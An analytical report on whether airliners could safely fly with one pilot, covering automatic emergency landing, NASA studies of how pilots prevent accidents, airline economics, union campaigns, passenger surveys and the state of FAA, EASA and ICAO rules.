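Makers of small aircraft have begun installing the kind of backup a single-pilot airliner would need. The FAA first certified Garmin's Autoland in 2020, on the single-engine Piper M600. Autoland starts when a passenger presses a button or when the aircraft detects that the pilot may be unable to fly. It chooses an airport based on factors such as weather, fuel and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. On today's airliners, the pilots choose the airport for an automatic landing.

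Garmin reported the first complete use in a real emergency on December 20, 2025, when a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air landed itself near Denver. The operator said that the cabin had lost pressure and the system had started automatically. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, but chose to leave the system on because of icing, cloud and mountains. Its radio messages still reported an incapacitated pilot. The landing shows that the system can work outside a test programme, though conscious pilots were able to monitor it.

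Automatic landing could also protect flights with two pilots, because a second pilot offers little protection against a cause that disables everyone at once. In 1999, a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart and five others lost cabin pressure. Both pilots became incapacitated, and the aircraft flew on until it ran out of fuel and crashed, killing everyone aboard. Like better cockpit displays, emergency landing systems on two-pilot aircraft would raise the safety standard that a single-pilot airliner has to match.

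The King Air landing is far from enough to show that such a system is reliable. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 230 incapacitations, a manufacturer would need nearly 700 successful rescues in a row. US airlines flying with one pilot in the 1990s would have had only about three cases a year, and at that rate the evidence would take more than two centuries to gather. Manufacturers would instead have to rely on test flights and simulations, which would need to include combined failures, such as a seizure that also jams the controls.

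## Evidence from routine flights that pilots prevent accidents

Accident reports and medical records cover flights on which something went wrong. If a pilot notices a problem early and deals with it, the flight usually lands as planned and nobody investigates. These records can therefore make pilots look like the weak point of aviation even if pilots prevent far more accidents than they cause.

This bias can affect decisions about automation. Researchers have linked human error to as many as 80% of accidents, and some companies treat that figure as a reason to remove people. In 2016 Uber, which was planning a network of air taxis, cited pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want full autonomy as quickly as possible. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, objected that this conclusion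 assumes people make flying less safe. Jon Holbrook, a researcher at NASA Langley, led the study, which looked for evidence of what pilots and air traffic controllers do right.

### Why a list of errors can mislead

Suppose 1,000 flights run into trouble that would destroy the aircraft if nobody acted. Crews save 990 and mishandle the other ten. Investigators would find pilot error in every accident, yet removing the pilots and changing nothing else would increase the number of accidents from ten to 1,000. Replacing the pilots with software that could save 995 of the flights would halve the number of accidents. The crews' accidents would all involve pilot error however good the software was, so the percentage of accidents involving pilot error can't show whether to replace the pilots.

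In *Rethinking Crew Error*, an earlier NASA Ames paper, Dismukes argued that even safety experts widely misinterpret the statistic. He accepted that accidents would fall dramatically if pilots never made mistakes, but questioned whether anyone could reasonably expect that.

Holbrook and colleagues compare the problem to one that the statistician Abraham Wald solved in the Second World War. Military planners wanted to add armour where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. Wald told them to protect the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back and so were missing from the planners' evidence. Accident investigators have the opposite gap, since they see mostly the aircraft that were lost.

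The loss of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 shows how a successful recovery can be poorly recorded. After a sensor gave false readings, software on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The same malfunction had occurred on the aircraft's previous flight. That crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric trim system that the software was using and landed safely, but left important details out of the maintenance log. Indonesian investigators listed this omission among the factors that contributed to the crash.

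### Four kinds of useful behaviour

Holbrook's team drew on the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who distinguishes two definitions of safety. Safety-I means that as few things as possible go wrong, so analysts study failures. Safety-II means that as many things as possible go right, so analysts must also study ordinary work. Hollnagel argues that work usually goes well because people keep adjusting to conditions that procedures do not cover. He calls a system resilient if it can keep operating through expected and unexpected events by making such adjustments.

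The team interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights at a US airport and asked each to describe an unplanned event they had experienced. It also interviewed 12 control-tower controllers, who averaged 33 years' experience. The team sorted the answers under Hollnagel's four abilities of a resilient system. The last column of the table shows which behaviours involve a colleague.

| Ability | Example | Example involving a colleague |
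|---|---|---|
| Anticipating: knowing what to expect | Realising that a published arrival route won't work and preparing another plan | Predicting what a crewmate doesn't know |
| Monitoring: knowing what to look for | Feeling an unusual weight on the controls, which might mean the fuel is unbalanced | Hearing stress or doubt in a crewmate's voice |
| Responding: knowing what to do | Slowing down for the aircraft ahead | Dividing tasks to balance the workload |
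| Learning: knowing what has happened | Using a rule of thumb, such as passing upwind of a thunderstorm | Teaching another crew member |

Ten of the 12 controllers estimated that they showed resilience at least once in every session at their position, and a controller works several sessions in a shift. These estimates may be too high, because the controllers had just heard a presentation about resilience and people tend to rate their own work generously. The interviews are better evidence of what these behaviours look like than of how often they occur.

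All 12 controllers had filed incident reports, but none had written about what went well. They told the researchers that adapting to routine problems was "what they get paid to do". The reporting forms don't prompt for such accounts either. The confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System had 47 categories for the problem and its causes, but only four for what the controller did about it. The controllers suggested 16 more, including correcting a pilot's mistaken read-back. Holbrook's team examined how the system classified events but did not analyse the reports themselves.

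Researchers analysed flight-recorder data that airlines collect to monitor routine flying. They took 500 flights that were too fast at 1,000 feet while approaching to land and 500 that were not, and trained a machine-learning model to recognise conditions earlier in the descent that tend to lead to excess speed. They then searched the normal flights for cases where the predicted risk had risen and fallen again. On one flight, the speed setting was unusually high until the pilot reduced it. On another, the aircraft was descending unusually fast and gaining speed until the pilot slowed the descent.

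The team published only these two flights as examples, so the analysis shows that the method can find recoveries but not how common they are. The data also can't show why the pilot acted or which of the two pilots noticed the problem.

A second analysis covered 980 departures from Barcelona. Before take-off, pilots must test the rudder and other control surfaces, but they can choose when. Nobody did the test before starting to taxi, and almost half did it during the turn onto the taxiway beside the runway. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that pilots have less to do at that point and can see how soon they will take off. The timing may reflect good planning or just habit, and the data don't show that it prevents accidents.

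### How often crews deal with malfunctions

The best evidence of what crews face on ordinary flights comes from line operations safety audits (LOSA), in which trained observers sit in the cockpit and record difficulties, errors and how the crew handles them. The Flight Safety Foundation (2005) traces the method to University of Texas researchers who wanted to see how well airline crews used crew resource management (CRM). They began in 1994 by observing 480 flights at Delta Air Lines' request.

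In 2013 a joint working group of the FAA and the aviation industry reported LOSA data from 9,155 flights worldwide. Observers recorded threats, meaning difficulties that the crew did not cause but had to manage. Bad weather was a threat on almost 60% of normal flights, and an aircraft malfunction was a threat on 20%. Only about one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had originally planned it and entered it in the flight computer.

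The 20% figure measures how common malfunctions are, not how well crews handle them, which observers measure separately. In an example in ICAO slides on the method, one airline's crews mismanaged 27 of 342 threats involving air traffic control, or about 8%, compared with 14% in the whole archive. The same rate for malfunctions would be better evidence of pilots' contribution than the 20% figure.

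Observers also see many errors. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, crews who followed the rules averaged 2.1 unintentional errors per flight, and crews who deliberately broke them at least twice averaged 7.5. Most errors do no harm, because someone corrects them or they don't matter.

A safe landing doesn't prove that the crew made good decisions. An approach is unstable if the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise outside its limits close to the runway, and airlines generally tell crews to break it off. In the FAA group's data, crews broke off only 3% of unstable approaches. They landed normally from 87%, and safely but outside some limit, such as slightly long, from the other 10%. Holbrook and colleagues warn against calling behaviour good just because the flight ended well. These figures also limit what their two flight-data examples show, since even a pilot who had done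 nothing about the speed would probably have landed safely.

Voluntary reports add detail that observers can miss. The Aviation Safety Reporting System received almost 2,000 a week around 2018. In *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures*, Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023) reviewed 20 reports and found several malfunctions in which standard checklists worked, but also that pilots struggled to decide when to stop investigating a fault and start planning a diversion. A lone pilot has to choose between these tasks, which two pilots can do at the same time. Because reporting is voluntary, these reports can't show how often crews succeed.

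### The 157,000-to-one comparison

Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a set of slides, used the malfunction figure in what he called a thought experiment. It has four inputs:

- Jet airliners made 244 million departures worldwide from 2007 to 2016.
- They had 388 accidents.
- Human error played a part in 80% of accidents.
- Crews managed a malfunction on 20% of normal flights.

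Of the 388 accidents, 80% is about 310. Subtracting the accidents from the departures leaves 243,999,612 flights, and 20% of those is 48,799,922.

| | Flights without an accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Crew managed a malfunction, or human error played a part | 48,799,922 | 310 |
| Neither | 195,199,690 | 78 |
| Total | 243,999,612 | 388 |

There were 48,799,922 flights with a managed malfunction and 310 accidents involving human error, or about 157,400 such flights for each accident. NASA's Human Contributions to Safety team repeated the comparison in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of the pilots' union ALPA, writing that pilots intervened "to keep flights safe" more than 157,000 times for every human error that contributed to an accident.

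The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio mostly reflects how rare accidents are. There were about 629,000 safe flights for each accident, and 20% divided by 80% is a quarter, so the ratio is a quarter of 629,000. If better engines halved the number of accidents and the percentages stayed the same, the ratio would double even if pilots did nothing differently.

The inputs also come from different populations. The 80% is the top of a 70–80% range for civil and military aviation combined, and "human error" can include mistakes by people other than pilots. Kramer and colleagues cite a figure of over 60% for the crew's part in fatal accidents to large transport aircraft, which would raise the ratio to about 210,000. With more than 9,000 flights, random sampling error in the 20% is less than one percentage point, but airlines that invite observers into their cockpits may not be typical. None of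 these corrections would bring the ratio close to one.

### Managing a malfunction and preventing an accident

The bigger weakness is that managing a malfunction does not necessarily prevent an accident. The 48.8 million flights include those with any fault that observers considered a threat, from a minor one to an engine failure. The FAA's working group noted that most malfunctions do not lead to accidents or incidents, and that designers protect against most known failures with backup systems or procedures.

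The ratio is more useful as a break-even point. If more than one in 157,000 of these malfunctions would have caused an accident had the pilots not acted, then pilots prevented more accidents by managing malfunctions than human error contributed to. At one in 10,000, they would have prevented about 4,880 accidents in ten years, almost 16 times the 310 linked to human error. At one in a million, they would have prevented only 49. Nobody has measured the true rate, which is part of why NASA and the FAA ran their crew-size experiment.

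Still, one in 157,000 is a very low threshold for an airliner with nobody aboard to run a checklist or choose another airport. Pilots also prevent accidents that don't start with a malfunction, for example by avoiding storms or catching a controller's mistake. Removing the pilots from today's airliners without adding anything to replace them would therefore very likely cause many more accidents than it prevented.

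A decision about replacing pilots with automation depends on how many in-flight problems the automation would handle. Crews deal with many malfunctions by following a checklist, which software could also do. The stronger case for pilots comes from failures that designers did not foresee. In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up and slowed sharply after its software used data from a sensor already known to be faulty. The crew had no checklist for this, but they recovered and landed safely. Interviewees told the FAA group that such failures might be becoming more common as aircraft systems become more interconnected.

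Automation prevents accidents too, and Holbrook's table leaves this out. According to the FAA group, mandatory terrain-warning systems, along with approach procedures that guide the aircraft's descent, have greatly reduced crashes in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. The group also cites investigators' finding that automatic stall protection played a positive role even in the 2009 landing of US Airways flight 1549 on the Hudson River, one of the most famous rescues by pilots.

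If automation did something useful on every flight and contributed to half of all accidents, Holbrook's method would give it about 1.26 million helpful flights for every accident it contributed to, eight times the pilots' ratio. Neither ratio can show whether automation should replace pilots.

Holbrook used the table to argue that anyone who counts only errors ignores most of what people do for safety, and he presents the study of failures and the study of successes as complementary. The comparison supports his conclusion well. The NASA team makes a stronger claim in the union magazine by treating every managed malfunction as a flight that pilots kept safe.

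### Whether one pilot would be enough

ALPA published the NASA team's article alongside material for its "Safety Starts with Two" campaign. The article's data support having skilled pilots on board, but they don't compare one pilot with two. Holbrook and colleagues deliberately studied individuals rather than teams. A lone pilot could still slow down for traffic or notice that the controls felt too heavy. The behaviours that involve a colleague would disappear or move to someone on the ground, but the study doesn't show how much safety depends on them.

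The Flight Safety Foundation reports that, on routine flights, crews whom observers rated as poor or marginal at monitoring and cross-checking were twice as likely to mishandle errors and let the aircraft get into an undesired state, as one would expect if the second pilot's checks matter. But the observers rated crews after watching the same flights, so seeing an error go badly may have lowered the rating. The report also compares two-pilot crews only with each other, and a crew that monitors poorly may have other weaknesses.

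Sarter and colleagues studied 14 accidents in which pilots prevented a worse outcome. They found that crews sometimes had to adapt a procedure or improvise a solution, and that a second pilot helped by sharing work and contributing different knowledge. In two of the best-known cases, more than two people helped in the cockpit. After United flight 232 lost its normal flight controls in 1989, an off-duty instructor worked the throttles alongside the three-person crew. Qantas flight 32 had five pilots in the cockpit when an engine broke apart in 2010.

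These cases show that extra people can help in a complicated emergency, but they would also be an argument for crews of three or more, which regulators no longer require. Sarter and colleagues chose accidents that pilots had kept from getting worse, so the sample can't show how often an extra person made no difference or got in the way.

Supporters of two-pilot crews can reply that good decisions depend on noticing a problem in time, which a second person makes more likely. Those who favor single-pilot flight can answer that software and ground staff could catch many of the same problems. Routine data could help settle the dispute if observers recorded who noticed each problem first, who fixed it and whether anything else would have caught it in time, because the important cases are those that only the second pilot caught.

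These cases would be fairly easy to count, but it would be much harder to estimate what would have happened if the second pilot had not caught the problem. Suppose that on one flight in ten, the second pilot catches a problem that no other person or system would have caught. Without those catches, today's accident rate would rise by less than 10% only if fewer than one in 629,000 of the missed problems led to an accident. No audit could measure a rate that low by observing flights. Researchers would have to give lone pilots the same problems in a simulator and see how far each problem developed.

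A trial on real flights could count unstable approaches, which are much more common than accidents. The same trained pilots could fly a small jet sometimes alone and sometimes with a colleague. This would avoid the gaps in training that complicate the Citation accident rates. If 4% of approaches were unstable with two pilots and 5% with one, about 6,700 flights of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a doubling of the airline accident rate with the same probability would take about 15 million flights of each kind. The trial would not show how closely unstable approaches predict accidents, or whether results from a small jet apply to an airliner.

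Existing records are hard to use for studying how pilots prevent accidents because the relevant information is kept separately. Flight recorders show what the aircraft did, and pilots' reports may explain why. Holbrook and colleagues point out that the FAA's system for sharing safety data removes the airline and time of the flight from much of it to protect the people involved, so researchers can't match the recordings with the reports. Their eight recommendations included forms that ask people what went well and a common framework for combining observers' notes, pilots' accounts and flight data.

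Since then, progress has mostly been in setting up ways to collect and share data. Holbrook presented a follow-up paper in 2020 on the opportunities and difficulties of using existing data. The Flight Safety Foundation now runs a programme called Learning From All Operations, which aims to learn from routine flights as well as accidents. NASA has made data-sharing agreements with partners and commissioned the foundation to write a research plan for 2025–2045 on systems that monitor, assess and reduce risks during operations. Other researchers have also taken up the approach. *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation utilising functional resonance analysis method* (2025) criticises earlier work on unstable approaches for concentrating on what went wrong, and uses a method that traces how ordinary variations in linked tasks combine.

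## Interests, opinion surveys and rules: why airliners still have two pilots

Manufacturers, airlines and pilots all stand to gain or lose from smaller crews, and they pay for or publicise much of the evidence in the dispute. As of late 2026, the United States and Europe still require at least two pilots on large airliners, and neither the FAA nor EASA is actively writing rules to change that.

### What manufacturers and airlines would gain

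Airbus has pushed hardest for smaller cockpit crews. In 2021 Reuters reported that it was working with Cathay Pacific on A350 flights with one pilot in the cockpit for much of the cruise, and hoped to begin them in 2025. Cathay Pacific said it had not committed to being the first customer. Airbus also pitched two freighters to FedEx in early 2022, according to ALPA's white paper *A Gamble with Safety* (2024), drawing on Aviation Week's reporting. The A350F would fly with one pilot in the cockpit during quiet parts of the cruise. The smaller A321F would start with two pilots and later be approved for one, with full single-pilot flights by 2030.

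Airbus has since backed away from those dates. Dubois writes in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that Dragonfly, Airbus's advanced automation project, may remain at the research stage for the coming years. Harris notes that Embraer over-optimistically promised single-pilot capability by 2025, while a more cautious Boeing research executive thought that cargo flights would come first and that passengers would need a "couple of decades" to accept the idea. All three manufacturers would benefit from an aircraft with lower crew costs, because it would give airlines a reason to replace their current aircraft.

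Removing one pilot would save a modest share of an airline's costs. Harris estimates that the two pilots account for almost 7% of operating costs. ALPA has estimated that removing one would cut the cost of a flight by about 4%, and another estimate is 2–3%. A third estimate, for an aircraft like the Boeing 737-300, is a saving of $1.25–4.38 million over 25 years, or $50,000–175,000 a year. A large European low-cost airline employs nine or ten pilots per aircraft, so it would save only about $10,000–40,000 a year for each first officer it no longer needed. That is less than most first officers earn, so the estimate probably either is old or already subtracts large new costs on the ground.

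Long-haul flights offer larger savings. According to NASA's concept paper, dropping one of four pilots would cut a flight's pilot costs by a quarter. An analyst told Khaleej Times that airlines add up the whole duty period, including 60–90 minutes before departure and a margin for delays, and carry a third pilot if the total exceeds the limit for two. Extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) would therefore save a pilot only if regulators let two pilots work a longer duty. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Rouwhorst, 2025), part of EASA's study, lists longer flights with the same two pilots as a possible result.

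Not all airlines want smaller crews. Jason Ambrosi, president of the pilots' union ALPA, said in 2023 that North American passenger airlines and the older European ones had no interest in them, but would come under pressure if regulators let competitors use them. This is a union leader's account of the airlines' views, though his reasoning about competition is sound.

Supporters also cite a pilot shortage. Boeing forecast that airlines would need 612,000 new pilots between 2021 and 2040, more than 60% of them because of industry growth. Boeing sells the aircraft that this growth would require. Slower growth would shrink the shortage. eMCO could make the shortage worse at first, because Europe's current medical limits would bar pilots over 60 from flying alone in cruise.

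Smaller crews would probably mean fewer flying jobs, although NASA's Parimal Kopardekar has suggested they need not, because cheaper tickets would bring more flights. If airlines passed on the whole 4% saving and every 1% off fares brought 2% more passengers, traffic would grow by about 8%. With half as many pilots on each flight, the number of flights would have to double to keep the same number of flying jobs. Some pilots could move to ground stations, but every such job reduces the saving.

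### What the unions stand to lose

ALPA represents over 80,000 pilots at 42 US and Canadian airlines, according to AVweb's *ALPA Renews Push for Mandatory ADS-B In*. Its board re-elected Ambrosi in October 2026. Keeping two-pilot crews is among the priorities for his new term, which begins in January 2027. ALPA started the "Safety Starts with 2" campaign in June 2023 with the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' unions, according to *RCO Update* (Francis, 2025), an article in ALPA's magazine.

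The campaign grew in early December 2026, when it was joined by the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), whose member unions cover cabin crew, ground staff, air traffic controllers and engineers. The decision follows a resolution that unions representing nearly 16.5 million transport workers adopted in Marrakech in October 2024, according to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The federation is open about its members' own stake, warning on its campaign page, *Safety Starts With 2*, "Today the cockpit, tomorrow the cabin, the ramp, the tower."

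ALPA's white paper bases its safety case mostly on redundancy, cross-checking and security. It attributes the safe outcomes in NASA's comparison of malfunctions and accidents to teams of at least two pilots, but the comparison did not separate the second pilot's contribution from the first's. FAA guidance on incapacitation gives ALPA stronger evidence. It reports 32 cases on small commercial aircraft flown by a single pilot, which led to 32 deaths. Over the same period, the other pilot recovered the aircraft normally in 51 airline cases. The small aircraft, however, had no other backup, such as a ground pilot or automatic landing.

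The white paper's technical argument has held up less well. ALPA wrote in 2024 that fully replacing a pilot's judgement would require artificial general intelligence, which experts expected to take several more decades. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of a minimal version before 2028 at more than half. ALPA also points out, quoting the FAA's William Kaliardos, that nobody can easily validate software against events nobody has thought of. This would remain a problem for certifying more capable software.

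Pilots also benefit from being scarce. In October 2025 ICAO's Assembly rejected a proposal from IATA, the airlines' trade association, to raise the age limit for airline pilots. ALPA welcomed the result on medical grounds in *ICAO Rejects Airline Industry Proposal to Raise Pilot Retirement Age* (2025). It therefore opposes both later retirement and smaller crews, either of which could ease a pilot shortage. Its safety arguments may be right in both cases, but both positions also serve its members' interest in pay and job security.

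### What surveys show

Most surveys of the public ask about aircraft with no pilot, which is a different proposal. Harris and ALPA report these results:

| Survey | Aircraft in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey from 2003 | No pilot | 10.5% would fly as passengers |
| Survey 12 years later | No pilot | 34.8% might fly |
| Ipsos poll that ALPA commissioned | No pilot, at several fare discounts | 18–27% would fly, depending on the discount |
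| Survey of airline passengers | One pilot | 50% would fly |
| Ipsos, 2022, more than 1,000 Americans | One pilot | 53% would not be comfortable |
| Same Ipsos poll | Remote pilot | 80% would not be comfortable |

In both results on single-pilot flight, the public is split about in half. A random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so 53% is only just a majority. The ITF campaign's claim that travellers "overwhelmingly" want two pilots goes further than these results, although people who would tolerate one pilot may still prefer two. Respondents objected more strongly to a remote pilot, which matters for single-pilot operations (SPO) because a ground operator would be part of the backup.

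The wording of a survey question affects the answers. "Willing to fly" prompts people to think about price and convenience, while "comfortable" prompts them to think about fear. A question that mentioned an automatic landing system would probably get a different answer from one that mentioned a pilot's heart attack. In the survey with a 50% result, people's willingness depended mainly on the pilot's health, trust in the technology, the ticket price and the airline's reputation.

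Opinion surveys don't measure safety. The share of people willing to board a pilotless airliner more than tripled between 2003 and 2015, though no airline had flown one. Surveys are useful for predicting whether tickets would sell. Harris warns that a drop in perceived safety could make a single-pilot airliner unviable even if it were safe, and that insurers and politicians also have to accept the aircraft.

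Pilots know the job well, and their comments can identify hazards that engineers have missed, such as the need for a toilet break during a long period alone. But their jobs are at stake, and those who answered the survey for EASA's study chose to take part. Their warnings are useful for deciding what to test, but they can't show how often a hazard would cause an accident.

### The rules in the United States

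Congress has considered the subject mainly through funding. Section 744 in one version of the 2018 FAA reauthorization bill would have created a research programme for single-pilot cargo aircraft assisted by remote and computer piloting, without changing the two-pilot rule. Unions at the cargo airlines opposed even the research, and Congress left the section out of the final law.

The unions have since tried to make the rule harder to change. In 2025, 190 members of the House of Representatives and 35 senators signed letters asking the Department of Transportation to defend the two-pilot standard, according to Francis. Support was substantial in both parties, though the signers were a minority of each chamber. Francis also reports that ALPA secured spending-bill language to stop federal money from advancing smaller crews at large airlines. Such language normally expires with the spending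 bill, so Congress would have to keep renewing it.

The FAA's recent decision to withdraw single-pilot exemptions for older Cessna Citation jets doesn't apply to airliners, but it shows how the agency judges a request to fly with one pilot. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) recounts that the agency granted the first exemption in 1984, reasoning that no data specifically showed that safety would fall and that the flights would themselves supply data. In effect, this put the burden of proof on the doubters. In 2026 the agency decided that the exemptions did not provide an equivalent level of safety and withdrew them.

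The accident figures behind that decision do not show how much a second pilot would have helped. According to AVweb's *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*, the FAA compared two groups of jets that pilots were flying alone, not single-pilot with two-pilot flights as the summary quoted earlier said. One group normally required two pilots and flew under the exemptions. The other consisted of models that the FAA had approved for one pilot, and it had about half as many accidents per aircraft. The FAA did not adjust for hours flown. The result suggests that one pilot is safer in an aircraft approved for one than in an aircraft designed for two, which agrees with what NASA and the FAA saw when they took a pilot out of a 737 simulator.

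FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford is open to a new path to single-pilot operation of small Citation jets, but he said in October that the agency "shouldn't be entertaining" any exemption that falls short of equivalent safety, according to AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*. The FAA has announced no such path for airliners.

### Europe's pause

EASA's timetable has slipped repeatedly. In 2021 it set out to study whether eMCO could enter European rules by 2025 and SPO by 2030. In 2023 EASA's Andrea Boiardi was still naming aircraft suitable for single-pilot cruise, chiefly the A350 and perhaps the Boeing 787 and 777X (AviTrader, 2023). By mid-2024 the agency expected no airline approvals before 2027. In January 2025 it moved its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

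The study it had commissioned ended in June 2025 without being able to demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. Gilbert, in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, sets out what EASA wants before it returns to the question. Manufacturers would first have to develop a "smart cockpit" with tools that:

- reduce the pilots' workload
- monitor their performance and alertness, and detect incapacitation
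- prevent security threats.

The benefit of these tools would then have to be shown with data and experience from normal two-pilot flights. This is close to what the ECA had asked for when it questioned why manufacturers who believed their technology was ready did not offer it to two-pilot crews.

The smart-cockpit work has since stopped as well. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) lists the task of writing rules for these cockpits as "on hold" and the eMCO study as completed. Manufacturers can still develop the equipment, but the rules that would help bring it into service have no active timetable, so the evidence EASA wants will take longer to collect. According to the same document, the agency is also reviewing its whole approach to the plan and has extended the current strategic priorities to the end of 2026, after which a new set could bring the subject back or leave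 it out.

ALPA accuses EASA of putting economics before safety, because the agency was working with manufacturers before it had a safety case. EASA paid for the study that stalled the idea, which counts against the accusation. But the agency handled the subject nervously. Rouwhorst records that EASA asked the researchers to stop updating their own website and kept them out of public conferences. The researchers had planned the final event as a public meeting for at least 50 outsiders, but it became a restricted one with 28 participants. Airbus, Dassault, Embraer, IATA and the pilots' federations joined the consultation group, but the list of key stakeholders included no passenger or cabin crew organisation.

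In a statement printed in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the ECA said that the discussion was "far from over".

### ICAO

Changing the rules only in Europe or the United States would not be enough for international flights, because other countries would have to accept the aircraft and their crews. In 2022 EASA asked ICAO's Assembly to start work on smaller crews. Costa Rica and IFALPA opposed the idea, arguing that it was immature and had not been shown to improve safety. According to ALPA, the Assembly neither approved the work nor ruled it out, so ICAO could take it up when resources allowed. A year later, an IFALPA representative said the work had moved to the bottom of the priority list.

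Supporters of eMCO submitted no paper to the next Assembly, in autumn 2025. Ambrosi credited the unions' preparation. EASA's study may also have been a reason, since it had reported its negative result only three months earlier.

The opponents submitted *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, in which the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and controllers (IFATCA) argue, without giving figures, that eMCO would raise airlines' costs instead of cutting them. They also write that IFALPA "concurs" that the risks are beyond tolerable levels, although EASA's researchers had concluded only that nobody could currently demonstrate equivalent safety. The Assembly need not meet again until 2028, but ICAO's panels and working groups continue between sessions. Francis reports that the unions expect the idea to return in those groups, possibly as a remedy for fatigue.

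### The main arguments and the best replies

Supporters of smaller crews point out that airlines have removed crew members before without harm. Harris writes that earlier reductions came with large advances in technology and that accident rates usually fell. ALPA fought the change from three crew members to two, and a task force appointed by President Reagan concluded in 1981 that two were safe. That history is a reason to be wary of predictions of disaster, but it is weak evidence about what would happen with one pilot. The earlier changes always left two pilots, and accident rates fell for many other reasons, including better engines and terrain warnings.

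The unions answer that reducing the crew is about money. This is largely true, and Harris agrees that the original purpose was to cut costs. But regulators rightly accept many other ways for airlines to save money, and the unions have financial interests too. Financial motives matter most when an interested party controls the evidence, as when manufacturers gave EASA's researchers few details of their systems for monitoring a lone pilot.

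The ECA's question about two-pilot cockpits is harder to answer, because equipment that makes a lone pilot as safe as today's crews might make two pilots safer still. The equivalent-safety test compares a new way of flying only with current practice, so a single-pilot airliner could pass it while being less safe than a two-pilot aircraft with the same equipment. Regulators already accept that kind of trade by not requiring a third pilot on short flights, even though one might occasionally help. The disagreement is partly about whether airlines may use better technology to save money or must use it to make flying safer, which simulator studies can't settle.

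ALPA argues that an attacker might exploit any link that lets the ground control the aircraft, but that if the pilot can switch off remote control, it may be unavailable when the pilot needs help or collapses. Secure links reduce the risk of a takeover but can't stop jamming. Designers could have the system restore remote control automatically when the pilot stops responding, but this would require reliable detection of incapacitation, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

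The better reply is to keep the ability to land on board and let the ground only advise, so that an attacker could send bad advice but not steer the aircraft. Harris describes a proposal for certification along these lines, in which control passes from the pilot to the aircraft's own systems. Safety then depends more on the automation and less on the link. The argument also applies mainly to SPO, since Harris expects ground staff to advise eMCO flights but thinks they are unlikely to control the aircraft's systems directly.

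The last argument is that two tired pilots may be worse than one rested pilot. According to an ALPA lawyer quoted by Francis, Airbus presents the A350 with one pilot in cruise as an answer to fatigue in parts of the world with weak rest rules. ALPA replies that those countries should have better rules. That would be the better solution, but crews will keep flying tired wherever governments don't adopt such rules. IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA add that sleep on board is often poor and that few airlines run full fatigue-management programmes. Both problems would also make eMCO harder to run safely.

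The comparison itself is misleading, however, because the pilot who flies alone first in eMCO has not yet rested. The captains who did this in EASA's A320 experiment became very sleepy. The benefit would come later, if both pilots were fresher for the landing. Researchers could test this by having crews fly the same simulated night flight, for the same length of time, with and without solo rest periods, and measuring their performance in cruise and on approach.
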